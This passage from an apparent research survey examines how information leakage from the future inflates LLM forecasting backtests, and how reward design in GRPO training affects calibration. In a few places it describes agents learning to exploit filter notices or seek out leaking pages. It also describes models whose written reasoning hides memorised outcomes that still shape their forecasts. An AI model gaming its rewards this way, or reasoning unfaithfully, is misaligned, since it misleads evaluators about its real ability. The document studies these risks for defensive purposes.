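Removing individual pages cannot correct hindsight in the search ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on word counts, or with an older embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Either could make the search less useful, because it would lose improvements in search technology along with the hindsight.

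### Comparing the defenses

Developers can filter live search results, save web pages before the outcome is known, search an archive of dated news, or use only questions that have not yet resolved. Each method loses evidence, takes more time, or both.

| Defense | What can still leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Live search with a model checking the results | Pages the checker misjudges; search ranking | Pages edited later; pages of uncertain date |
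| Web pages saved before the outcome | Search ranking, if a current search engine orders the pages | Pages nobody saved; periods nobody planned for |
| Dated news archive | Articles with wrong dates | Many company, government and data pages |
| Live questions only | Almost nothing about the outcome | Waiting for questions to resolve |

#### Filtering with a model

Chai and colleagues use a language model to filter everything an agent finds on the web, removing anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the forecast date. On 61 past questions, this lowered the scores of five agents by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. Without the filter, one agent gave Apple's highest price on January 23, 2026, as exactly $249.41 in all three attempts. With it, the same agent answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. Much of the drop in scores must come from blocked leaks, but some may come from legitimate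 evidence that the filter removed. Chai and colleagues designed the filter to block a page when in doubt, but it still let through the box-office result with the wrong date.

The filter model is given the correct answer, which makes leaks easier to spot but also lets the outcome influence what the agent can read. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) notes that the filter blocked a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome. The agent is also told when the filter blocks a page it tries to open, and an agent trained in this setting might learn to use these notices as clues to the outcome.

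Wang and colleagues instead give their reviewing model only the page and the forecast date. The model removes menus, related-article boxes and live price displays, then judges whether the remaining text could have been public by that date. If the timing remains unclear, the system withholds the whole page, and the agent gets the same error message as for a page that failed to load. The model found later information in 16% of about 303,000 page reviews. Reviewing for all the experiments cost about $1,200.

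In a test, the reviewer checked 3,087 pages for 100 questions twice, using more reasoning the second time. The two decisions matched for 95.7% of pages. The first check passed only 14 pages that the second found to contain later information. But those pages could affect up to 14 of the 100 questions, and the test would not reveal pages that the reviewer misjudged both times.

Even a filter that caught every page containing later information would distort the evidence. Suppose an article in March predicted that a merger would fail, and an editor updated it in June to report that the merger had gone through. The filter would discard the updated page, but a forecaster in March would have read the original and perhaps believed it. Paleka and colleagues warn that removing such misleading evidence makes the backtest easier than the real task.

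Developers can also check the forecaster's reasoning for later information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasoning into separate claims and look up when each one became public. They weight each claim by its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction score when that claim is added, over every possible order of adding the claims. They measure leakage as the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to claims that became public after the forecast date.

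One study tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff. Leaked claims carried less than 1% of the weight in the models' written reasoning without search, and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. When the system checked the claims and based the final forecast only on those that passed, the share fell to 3% to 4%. But the check and the measurement use much the same procedure, so both may miss the same leaks. Neither can detect information that influenced the forecast but does not appear in the written reasoning.

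#### Saving pages before the outcome

A page saved before an event cannot contain its outcome, whatever date the page carries. The research company FutureSearch built a series of backtests on this idea, starting with *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, 2025). *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million saved documents. For the third, FutureSearch collected tens of thousands of pages per question.

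Wang and colleagues explain that the search tool in this series ranks results using live Google search, then drops pages that are not in the saved collection. The developers acknowledge that this ranking may introduce hindsight. The pages for each question must also be collected while the question is still open, so such a collection can't be built for a period that has already passed.

Tao and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by saving the search results themselves, including which pages each service returned. They repeated the searches every two days for 150 questions, at a total cost of about $130. The drawback is that a forecaster tested later cannot run its own queries. When the models did much worse than the market, the most common reason was that the saved results lacked a fact that was already public.

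#### Replaying dated news

News archives are easier to build after the fact because someone else has already saved the articles. *FutureSim*, by Goel and colleagues, replays 7.36 million articles from Common Crawl News day by day. An agent starts with 7.12 million and gains access to another 244,000 over 88 simulated days. Because the agent can run commands on a computer, Goel and colleagues also block its access to the web and to the folders that contain later articles. They chose an archive after finding faults in the date filters of commercial search services such as Brave.

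*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.8 million articles from the same source and has agents revisit each question on several dates. How well this keeps out later information depends on the dates assigned to the articles. The date is the publication time in the page's metadata for 58.6% of articles, the time of the last modification for 28.3%, and the time when Common Crawl saved the page for 13.1%. If an editor changed an article before Common Crawl saved it but did not update the metadata, the new text would appear in the archive under the old date.

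Ye and colleagues also make no forecasts in the last two days before a question closes, and they have a model check the 15 most relevant articles for leaks. The same model rejects questions without enough evidence. The model's two checks together removed a quarter of the remaining training events and 39% of the remaining test events. But an agent can search the entire archive, so it may find a leaking article that was not among the 15.

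Wang and colleagues make the stricter choice of dating every article by when Common Crawl saved it. Some articles then appear later than they should, but none can contain information from after its assigned date. Their archive also includes old versions of Wikipedia pages, and its ranking uses only word statistics from before the forecast date. *FutureSim* and *Forecast-Dojo* instead rank articles with an embedding model from mid-2025, which cannot have learned from the events of 2026.

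A news archive leaves out some evidence that a web search could find. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the same 287 questions with different sources. On average, the archive alone gave the models about four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score that they got from the archive and the filtered web together. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive, 0.174 with the filtered web and 0.173 with both. The filtered web helped most with questions about technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on the website of a company or regulator. Its small advantage over the archive could come from such pages, from leaks that the reviewer missed, or from both.

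#### Using only live questions

With live questions, a forecaster can search the entire web without losing valid evidence or finding the outcome, unless the answer is already effectively public. For example, a film's review score may have already passed the level in the question. But researchers have to wait for live questions to resolve, and two systems tested on different days read different news, so it is hard to tell whether one is better or just had more information.

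For training, a news archive that dates articles by when they were saved seems the best compromise. It loses a modest amount of evidence, but it does not depend on a model to recognize every leak. Live questions are better kept for the final test.

### Why leakage does more harm in training

If a leak inflates a test score, researchers can repeat the test with cleaner evidence, but a leak during training changes the model. Suppose a model searches for evidence in four rollouts on a question that resolves yes. In two of them it finds an updated page and answers 0.99, and in the other two it relies on older news and answers 0.6 and 0.7. The Brier scores are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.063.

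The update makes the two leaking rollouts more probable, including the search queries that led to the page. It makes the rollout at 0.7 less probable, although that was the better of the two honest forecasts. Over thousands of questions, the model could learn to look for frequently updated pages and to trust anything that resembles a result. On a live question, no page has the result, and the model may give too much weight to a confident preview.

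Leaks are less dangerous when researchers collect the evidence before training, as Mantic does, because the model cannot learn to search for them. It can still learn to rely on any leaks already in the text.

None of these studies measured how much harm leaking evidence does in training. That would require training two copies of an agent, one with leaking evidence and one without, and comparing them on live questions. The closest result comes from Chandak and colleagues, who found that training on unfiltered questions was harmful. Leaking search results could plausibly have a similar effect, but its size is unknown.

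Testing an agent with the same archive it used in training may not reveal the problem, because a habit of finding misdated articles would also raise its test score.

### Auditing the evidence

A team can check its own backtest by saving the exact text the forecaster receives, including search snippets, and grading a sample for leaks. It should choose questions at random and grade every page for each one, because grading only a few pages per question would miss most leaks. A hundred questions is a reasonable start. If none of them has a leak, the share of all questions with leaks is probably below about 3%, because the chance of finding none would be less than 5% if the share were higher.

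The 0–4 scale from El Lahib and colleagues works for grading pages. The grading model should come from a different developer than the forecaster. It should first judge, without being given the answer, whether a page contains later information. It should then receive the answer and judge how much the page reveals. People should also grade some pages, including enough at each grade to show where the model makes mistakes.

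The team then runs the forecaster again without the flagged pages and compares the scores on the same questions. A search agent has to start over, because a leaked fact may have shaped its later queries. Removing pages can also hurt the score by leaving the forecaster less to read. To measure that effect, the team does a third run that instead removes the same number of randomly chosen clean pages. If the score falls much further without the flagged pages than without the random ones, leakage was probably inflating it. If an archive has an older version of a flagged page, the team should restore that version so that the forecaster gets the evidence people had at the time.

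During training, the team can repeat the grading at regular intervals and track the share of rollouts that open a flagged page. If that share rises while the questions and the search tool stay the same, the model is probably learning to find leaks.

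## Checking whether the model has already learned the answers

A forecaster given only news from before an outcome can still recall that outcome from its training text. This can't happen if the question resolves after the model's true knowledge cutoff, but developers often don't know the exact date of that cutoff.

### How outcomes get into the weights

Training text can reveal the answer to a question without containing the question or stating the answer. For example, if the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, a model with a mid-2024 cutoff may have been trained on text from the following months about layoffs, emergency budgets and interest-rate cuts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe this as an indirect route, because later events determine both the answer and what people write afterwards. Searching the training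 text for the question's wording would not detect this kind of leak.

Later rounds of training can give a model information from after its stated cutoff. Developers usually follow the first, largest stage of training with a stage based on people's ratings of the model's answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that the stated cutoff may cover only the first stage, so the model can learn a little about later events from ratings collected after that date. A company's standing instructions to a model can also include newer information, without any further training. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

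A remembered outcome distorts training in the same way as a web page that reveals the answer, because it rewards recall instead of forecasting.

### Choosing a safe date

Companies state a cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, but they do not guarantee that the model has no later knowledge. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it did not identify a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15, although officials had announced the meeting only on November 8. This is not conclusive, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit and the exact day may have been a guess.

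Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and the models most often answered October 2023 or June 2024 when Chandak and colleagues asked them. They usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future, but they could still have learned some things about that year.

The release date is the safest cutoff to use if the model's weights do not change afterwards. Chandak and colleagues used it for Qwen3, which came out in April 2025, and tested their forecaster on questions from May to August. This keeps answers Qwen3 has already learned out of the test set, but the training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, so Qwen3 may already have learned some of their answers.

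Starting at the release date also excludes questions that resolve between the cutoff and the release. Paleka and colleagues suggest starting a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. That seems reasonable for training, which needs thousands of questions, as long as developers also check for leakage. The release date is a better starting point for a final test.

### Why before-and-after scores are misleading

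Researchers usually compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it learned the answers in training.

Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so memory could not have helped. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its Brier score with the crowd's in each half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using this check would have wrongly concluded that all four had already learned some of the answers.

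The likely cause is that models know more about times near their cutoff. A model that has read about a negotiation up to last month can forecast its next step better than its state a year from now. This recency effect comes from legitimate knowledge, but it produces the same pattern as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models on the same months, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to 0.017 or less and none was significant. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had passed the original check only because its late cutoff left a short period to compare.

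Testing the model on more questions would not show whether leakage improved its score. Suppose its Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without any memory of the outcomes, it might have scored 0.20 in both periods, in which case leakage improved the earlier score by 0.05. Or it might have forecast the earlier events better because it knew more about the period, and leakage had no effect. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in either case, so more questions would only make the two score estimates more precise.

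Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, leakage could have contributed anywhere from 0 to 0.85 in this example. The upper limit is the worst possible Brier score, 1, minus 0.15. For the same reason, a backtest may contain leakage even if scores before and after the cutoff are equal, since the earlier questions may have been harder and the model may have made up the difference by remembering answers.

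### How much a partial memory helps

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Call its honest forecast h, the outcome y, and the forecast it actually gives p. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score is

(p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)².

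Without memory of the answer, the forecast would have had a squared error of (h − y)². Memory therefore reduces that error by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.3 without memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.7² = 0.49. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome, the forecast becomes 0.65 and the squared error falls to 0.35² = 0.1225, a 75% reduction. Pulling it only 30% of the way (w = 0.3) still reduces the error by 51%.

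How much memory reduces the error also depends on how large the error would have been without it. If the model would have forecast 0.95 without remembering the outcome, its error would have been only 0.0025, and perfect memory could have reduced it only slightly. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that received a lot of coverage, and the average rate of contamination across all questions is a poor measure of its effect on the score. The formula assumes that memory never misleads the model, but a model that remembered a false report could do worse than one with no memory of the event.

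### Two ways to measure leakage

Researchers need information besides the model's scores to separate leakage from recency, such as a known cutoff date. Forecasting ability should change gradually with time, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average error jumps there, the size of the jump measures how much leakage was reducing the error just before that date. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

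The jump measures leakage only for questions near the cutoff. Estimating leakage in earlier years requires a further assumption about how the model's error without leakage would have changed going back in time. The method can also miss leakage near the cutoff, because two things make the jump smaller. Developers may not have collected much text about the last few outcomes before the cutoff, and some later outcomes, such as an election with decisive polls, are effectively settled before it.

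The other option, called difference-in-differences, is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.14 on earlier questions to 0.20 on later ones, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22. The control's increase of 0.03 reflects recency and any change in difficulty. The tested model's score rises by 0.06, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.03. Adding this to 0.14 gives the tested model an adjusted score of 0.17 on the earlier questions.

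The control can be less accurate than the tested model, but its score has to change with timing in the same way. An old, weak model may gain so little from recent knowledge that its score hardly changes. If its score rose by only 0.01 in the example, the estimated leakage would be 0.05, and some of that would really be the effect of recency. If the control gained more from recency than the tested model, researchers would underestimate leakage. Good controls are hard to find because a model that wasn't trained on the earlier outcomes usually has an older cutoff, so the time between its cutoff and each question is different. Researchers can compare how the two models' scores change with timing on later questions, where neither was trained on the outcomes, but they can't directly check whether the scores would change in the same way on the earlier ones.

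### Testing the methods on planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on leakage they had planted themselves. They trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly general text but also news-style articles about forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. They trained one copy on articles that stated the outcomes and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed, so that both got the same recent background but only one got the answers. For each of the 988 questions, they randomly chose whether its article would appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

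The model that had read the outcomes had a better Brier score than its twin by about 0.01 after one article, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. On questions without an article, the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Other researchers had found a similar pattern in Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch on text with test questions planted in it. Planting one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

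The benefit was largest on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. After 64 articles, it ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth to 0.128 on the hardest. The predictions fell within the margin of error for four of the five difficulty groups at 16 articles and three of the five at 64. The largest error was on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read and the formula overestimated the benefit.

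The jump method detected the planted leakage at the right date. Error rose by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff in the model that had read the outcomes and by only 0.012 in its twin, which had not. At a date four months earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimated jump was −0.014.

But the average benefit on the planted questions was only 0.024, less than half the size of the jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were no, which taught the model to lean toward no in general. This did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were no, but made its forecasts worse afterwards. The jump therefore combined the benefit of memory before the cutoff with the harm from this bias after it. A jump is good evidence of leakage, but subtracting its full size from a model's score could overcorrect.

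### What the methods found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff, but the test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. In the twin experiment, even 64 articles per question improved the score by only 0.063, so the test could miss a good deal of leakage in these models.

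GPT-5.5 did show a jump in a more sensitive comparison, which used forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 archived by ForecastBench. Those forecasts were made before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leakage. Measured against them, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), compared with only 0.034 in the first comparison. The two results are compatible because MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have January 2026 cutoffs and may have learned some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of GPT-5.5's leakage in the first comparison.

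The evidence that GPT-5.5 had already learned some of the answers is fairly strong, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The same kind of comparison also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no model had a cutoff, so the exact size of GPT-5.5's jump is uncertain.

The control method found no significant leakage in five other models. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, did 0.060 better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, but the difference fell to 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control. The choice of control matters, because the difference was still 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a deliberately poor match. The result does not rule out leakage in Qwen3.5, because the model's cutoff is some time in 2026. It may have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and equal leakage in the two periods would cancel out.

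The jump method detects leakage in real models when the leakage is large. On programming problems dated by contest, where researchers had already documented contamination, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at each model's knowledge cutoff.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore everything it learned after a chosen date, developers could use decades of old questions. The simplest way to try this is to give the model an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023."

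*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes tests of this idea on three models. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly for a later fact, such as who is president, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Most forecasting questions are of this indirect kind. Models trained to reason at length did better on indirect questions, with success rates of roughly 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3.

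The wording of the prompt also matters. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact before answering. This prompt worked best on the indirect questions, raising GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

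Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 Metaculus forecasting questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. The figure was 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, where models have probably read far more about the outcomes.

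Difficulty does not explain the remaining gap, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. Some of the gap may come from background knowledge of the period rather than remembered outcomes. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. DeepSeek could have remembered the answers or known more about the period. The method fails in both cases, because a model that followed the instruction would have used neither kind of knowledge.

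Checking the model's written reasoning is not enough to detect whether it has already learned the answers. With the instruction in place, more than 98% of the reasoning texts that Li and colleagues examined did not refer to later events, yet the models kept their advantage. The models trained for reasoning made the fewest such references but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

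Even so, some memorized information shows up in the written reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a date instruction but no search, later information made up 1.0% to 5.2% of the weight in their reasoning on questions from before their cutoffs, compared with 0.6% or less on questions from after them.

*TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rely only on evidence from before each question's date. This could work better than prompting, but rewarding reasoning that appears to use only earlier evidence might also teach the model to leave later information out of its explanations while still using it in its forecasts. Researchers would have to test such a model's forecasts as well as its explanations.

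### Models trained only on older text

A more dependable solution is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a fixed date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a version of ChronoGPT trained only on text up to 1999, including its instruction-following examples. Forecasting questions for this model could cover more than two decades of later events, which would provide far more outcomes to train on than are available for a new model.

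These models are much weaker than the leading ones, because less text is available and training a large model for every date is expensive. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. They come close to Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B from 2023, but they are much smaller than the 120-billion-parameter model in the scoring-rule study. Decades of extra questions might not make up for starting with a weaker model.

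The date limit can also fail if the text has wrong dates or later additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase from the scanned pages. One way to check a date limit is to measure how well the model predicts text from successive years. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse at predicting text from later years, as it should if the limit works.

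Date-limited models can show how much later knowledge matters for a task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used one to predict next-day stock returns from news. The model's predictions earned about as much for the risk taken as those of leading models without a date limit, so later knowledge probably gave those leading models little advantage. *DatedGPT* did find an advantage from later knowledge in predictions based on news headlines, but not with the weaker ChronoGPT models.

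Date-limited models also make good baselines for detecting memory. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past US economic growth, giving them only a date. Date-limited models that could not have known the answers reached an AUC of up to 0.64, because some periods are generally associated with stronger growth. An auditor who expected 0.5 from a model without memory would have mistaken this for leakage. Most modern models did better than the date-limited ones on the same questions, which is much stronger evidence that they remembered the outcomes than a score above 0.5.

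## Choosing the reward and updating the model

In the basic training step, shown in the Starship example, the model makes several forecasts on one question, and the update reinforces those that score above their average. Whether this produces good probabilities depends on the exact reward and update. In the simplest setup, the model gets the same news articles for every forecast, so the forecasts differ only in their reasoning and final probability.

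### One update, step by step

For a question with outcome y, the model writes a group of G rollouts. If rollout i ends in the probability pᵢ and the reward is the Brier score, it earns

rᵢ = −(pᵢ − y)²

The minus sign makes higher rewards better. The software then subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, which gives the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The update raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's text in proportion to the rollout's advantage. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used groups of four rollouts, Mantic used eight, and the Tinker recipe from Thinking Machines uses 32.

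The table shows this calculation for the four Starship rollouts from earlier. The last column assumes that 70% of questions with similar evidence resolve yes.

| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

The forecast of 0.9 gains the most when the rocket flies, but it loses so much when the rocket stays on the ground that its average is slightly below zero. The forecast of 0.7 has the highest average, so over many such questions the updates favor it.

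### Why one outcome can teach a probability

No single question tells the model that the right answer was 0.7. A yes pushes the forecast p toward 1 and a no pushes it toward 0, but the strength of the push depends on p. After a yes, raising the forecast slightly improves the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − p). After a no, lowering it improves the reward at a rate of 2p. If 70% of similar questions resolve yes, the average push is

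0.7 × 2(1 − p) − 0.3 × 2p = 2(0.7 − p).

This is positive below 0.7, negative above it and zero at 0.7, so the forecasts settle there.

Subtracting the group average preserves this balance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with G rollouts in a group, the subtraction only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, because each rollout's own reward is part of the average. With eight rollouts, the expected update keeps its direction and seven-eighths of its size.

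They also tested the idea on artificial data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a hidden probability, and drew one yes-or-no outcome for each question. In place of a language model, they used a simple table that assigned each category a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it only on these single outcomes, with the log score as the reward, and it recovered the hidden probabilities almost exactly, with a calibration error of 0.002.

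Training a real model is harder because the questions aren't grouped by similarity. It also requires many similar questions. In the Starship example, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.6 improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, but on any one question the score either improves by 0.07 or worsens by 0.13. The average gain reaches twice its standard error after about 340 similar questions. Drawing more rollouts per question does not reduce this number, because all rollouts on a question share the same outcome.

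### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

After subtracting the average reward, the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which keeps the updates at a similar size across questions. This is fairly harmless on a math problem with a fixed answer, since it changes how much the problem counts but not how its answers rank.

The spread of rewards across rollouts depends on how the question resolves. For the four Starship rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.130 after a yes and 0.236 after a no, so dividing by it gives yes outcomes more weight relative to no outcomes. This raises the average advantage of the 0.9 forecast from −0.005 to +0.33, just above the 0.7 forecast's +0.31, so training now favors the overconfident answer.

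Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out the general rule in *ALPHABET*, which describes a method for training forecasting agents. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts when k happens. With large groups, the update behaves as if the probability of outcome k were

q̃ₖ = [qₖ / (σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ / (σⱼ + ε)]

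where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This equals the true probability only if the rewards are equally spread out for every outcome. Otherwise the model learns to report the wrong number, although the score itself is proper.

Take a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.8, and suppose the forecasts are already scattered closely and symmetrically around 0.8 with a standard deviation of s. Under the Brier score, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2 × 0.2 × s = 0.4s after a yes and 2 × 0.8 × s = 1.6s after a no. Ignoring ε, the effective target is

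(0.8 / 0.4s) / (0.8 / 0.4s + 0.2 / 1.6s) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

As the forecasts move toward 0.94, the target moves too, because the two standard deviations depend on the forecasts. When the forecasts are near 0.94, the target is about 0.985, and when they reach that, it is 0.996. The target's odds are always the current forecast's odds multiplied by the true odds, here 4 to 1, so the target keeps moving toward 1.

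The upward and downward pushes described earlier explain why. A correct Brier update has an upward push of 2(1 − p) and a downward push of 2p, and the difference between them stops the forecast at the right place. When the forecasts are close together, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the push. Dividing by it makes every push equally strong, so the forecast always moves toward the more common outcome. The same happens with the log score when the forecasts are close together.

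Bereket and Leskovec saw this in their artificial data. With the division, the model gave the highest available probability to every category above 0.5 and the lowest to every category below it, and its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real biology experiments to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%), because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls.

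Ye and colleagues ran the comparison on news events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division under each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, and tested every saved version on questions from Forecast-Dojo. Under both rewards, the division made the probabilities steadily worse during training, as measured by either score. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was correct did not change significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. This is the best available test because it uses a large model and real questions, and each pair of runs differs only in the division.

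When a question has more than two possible answers, the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. Depending on how the rewards are spread out, it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another. The proof also assumes that all rollouts have the same evidence, which isn't true when each one runs its own searches.

Leaving out the division fixes this. Mantic, Chandak and colleagues, and both studies by Turtel and colleagues discussed here leave it out in their best-performing runs, and many papers call the resulting method Dr. GRPO. In their scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues also drop the common penalty for moving too far from the original model, because it would make forecasts less accurate in order to keep them similar to the model's old ones.

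### When the outcomes are too noisy

Fixing the update does not guarantee that a model will learn from outcomes. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used math word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. Levy rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model either for being close to the real answer or for being close to a random outcome of 0 or 100, with the real answer as the chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the model trained on real answers got about 75% of the problems exactly right. The model trained on random outcomes got about 65%, slightly less than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

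This test is harsher than forecasting, since an answer of 61 counts as wrong when the correct one is 60, and 512 examples is very few for such noisy feedback. Levy also divided by the standard deviation, and in an October 2026 note regrets this and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. In another failure in the thesis, models trained on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus ended up answering 50% to everything. The division can't easily explain this, because it usually pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1. Levy blamed the noise and used market prices as the target instead.

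Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) had a similar problem in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model based on the actual result failed, and the noisy updates also corrupted its written reasoning. The researchers replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. The model then became as well calibrated as the betting market.

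That works for football because there are thousands of past games to count. It also limits what the model can learn, and a plain statistical table reached the same Brier score as the model. No such table exists for whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March, so developers who train on news events usually have to accept noisy outcomes and use more questions.

### Choosing among proper scores

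Proper scores differ in how much they penalize errors at different probabilities. For a small error near a probability t, the expected penalty is proportional to the squared error times a weight that depends on t. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score's weight is 1/[t(1 − t)], so it penalizes the same error 2.8 times as much near 0.1 as near 0.5.

In their scoring-rule study, Turtel and colleagues tested whether this matters by training GPT-OSS-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the reward. They tested each version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. The rewards were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability p given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Of the beta scores, Beta(2,8) has most of its weight at low probabilities, and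 Beta(8,8) has nearly all of it around 0.5.

| Reward | Weight near 0.1 relative to 0.5 | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 2.8 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
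| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards helped, and four of them gave similar Brier scores. The version trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC, and the one trained with the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Their Brier scores differed by 0.0005, which is too small to matter.

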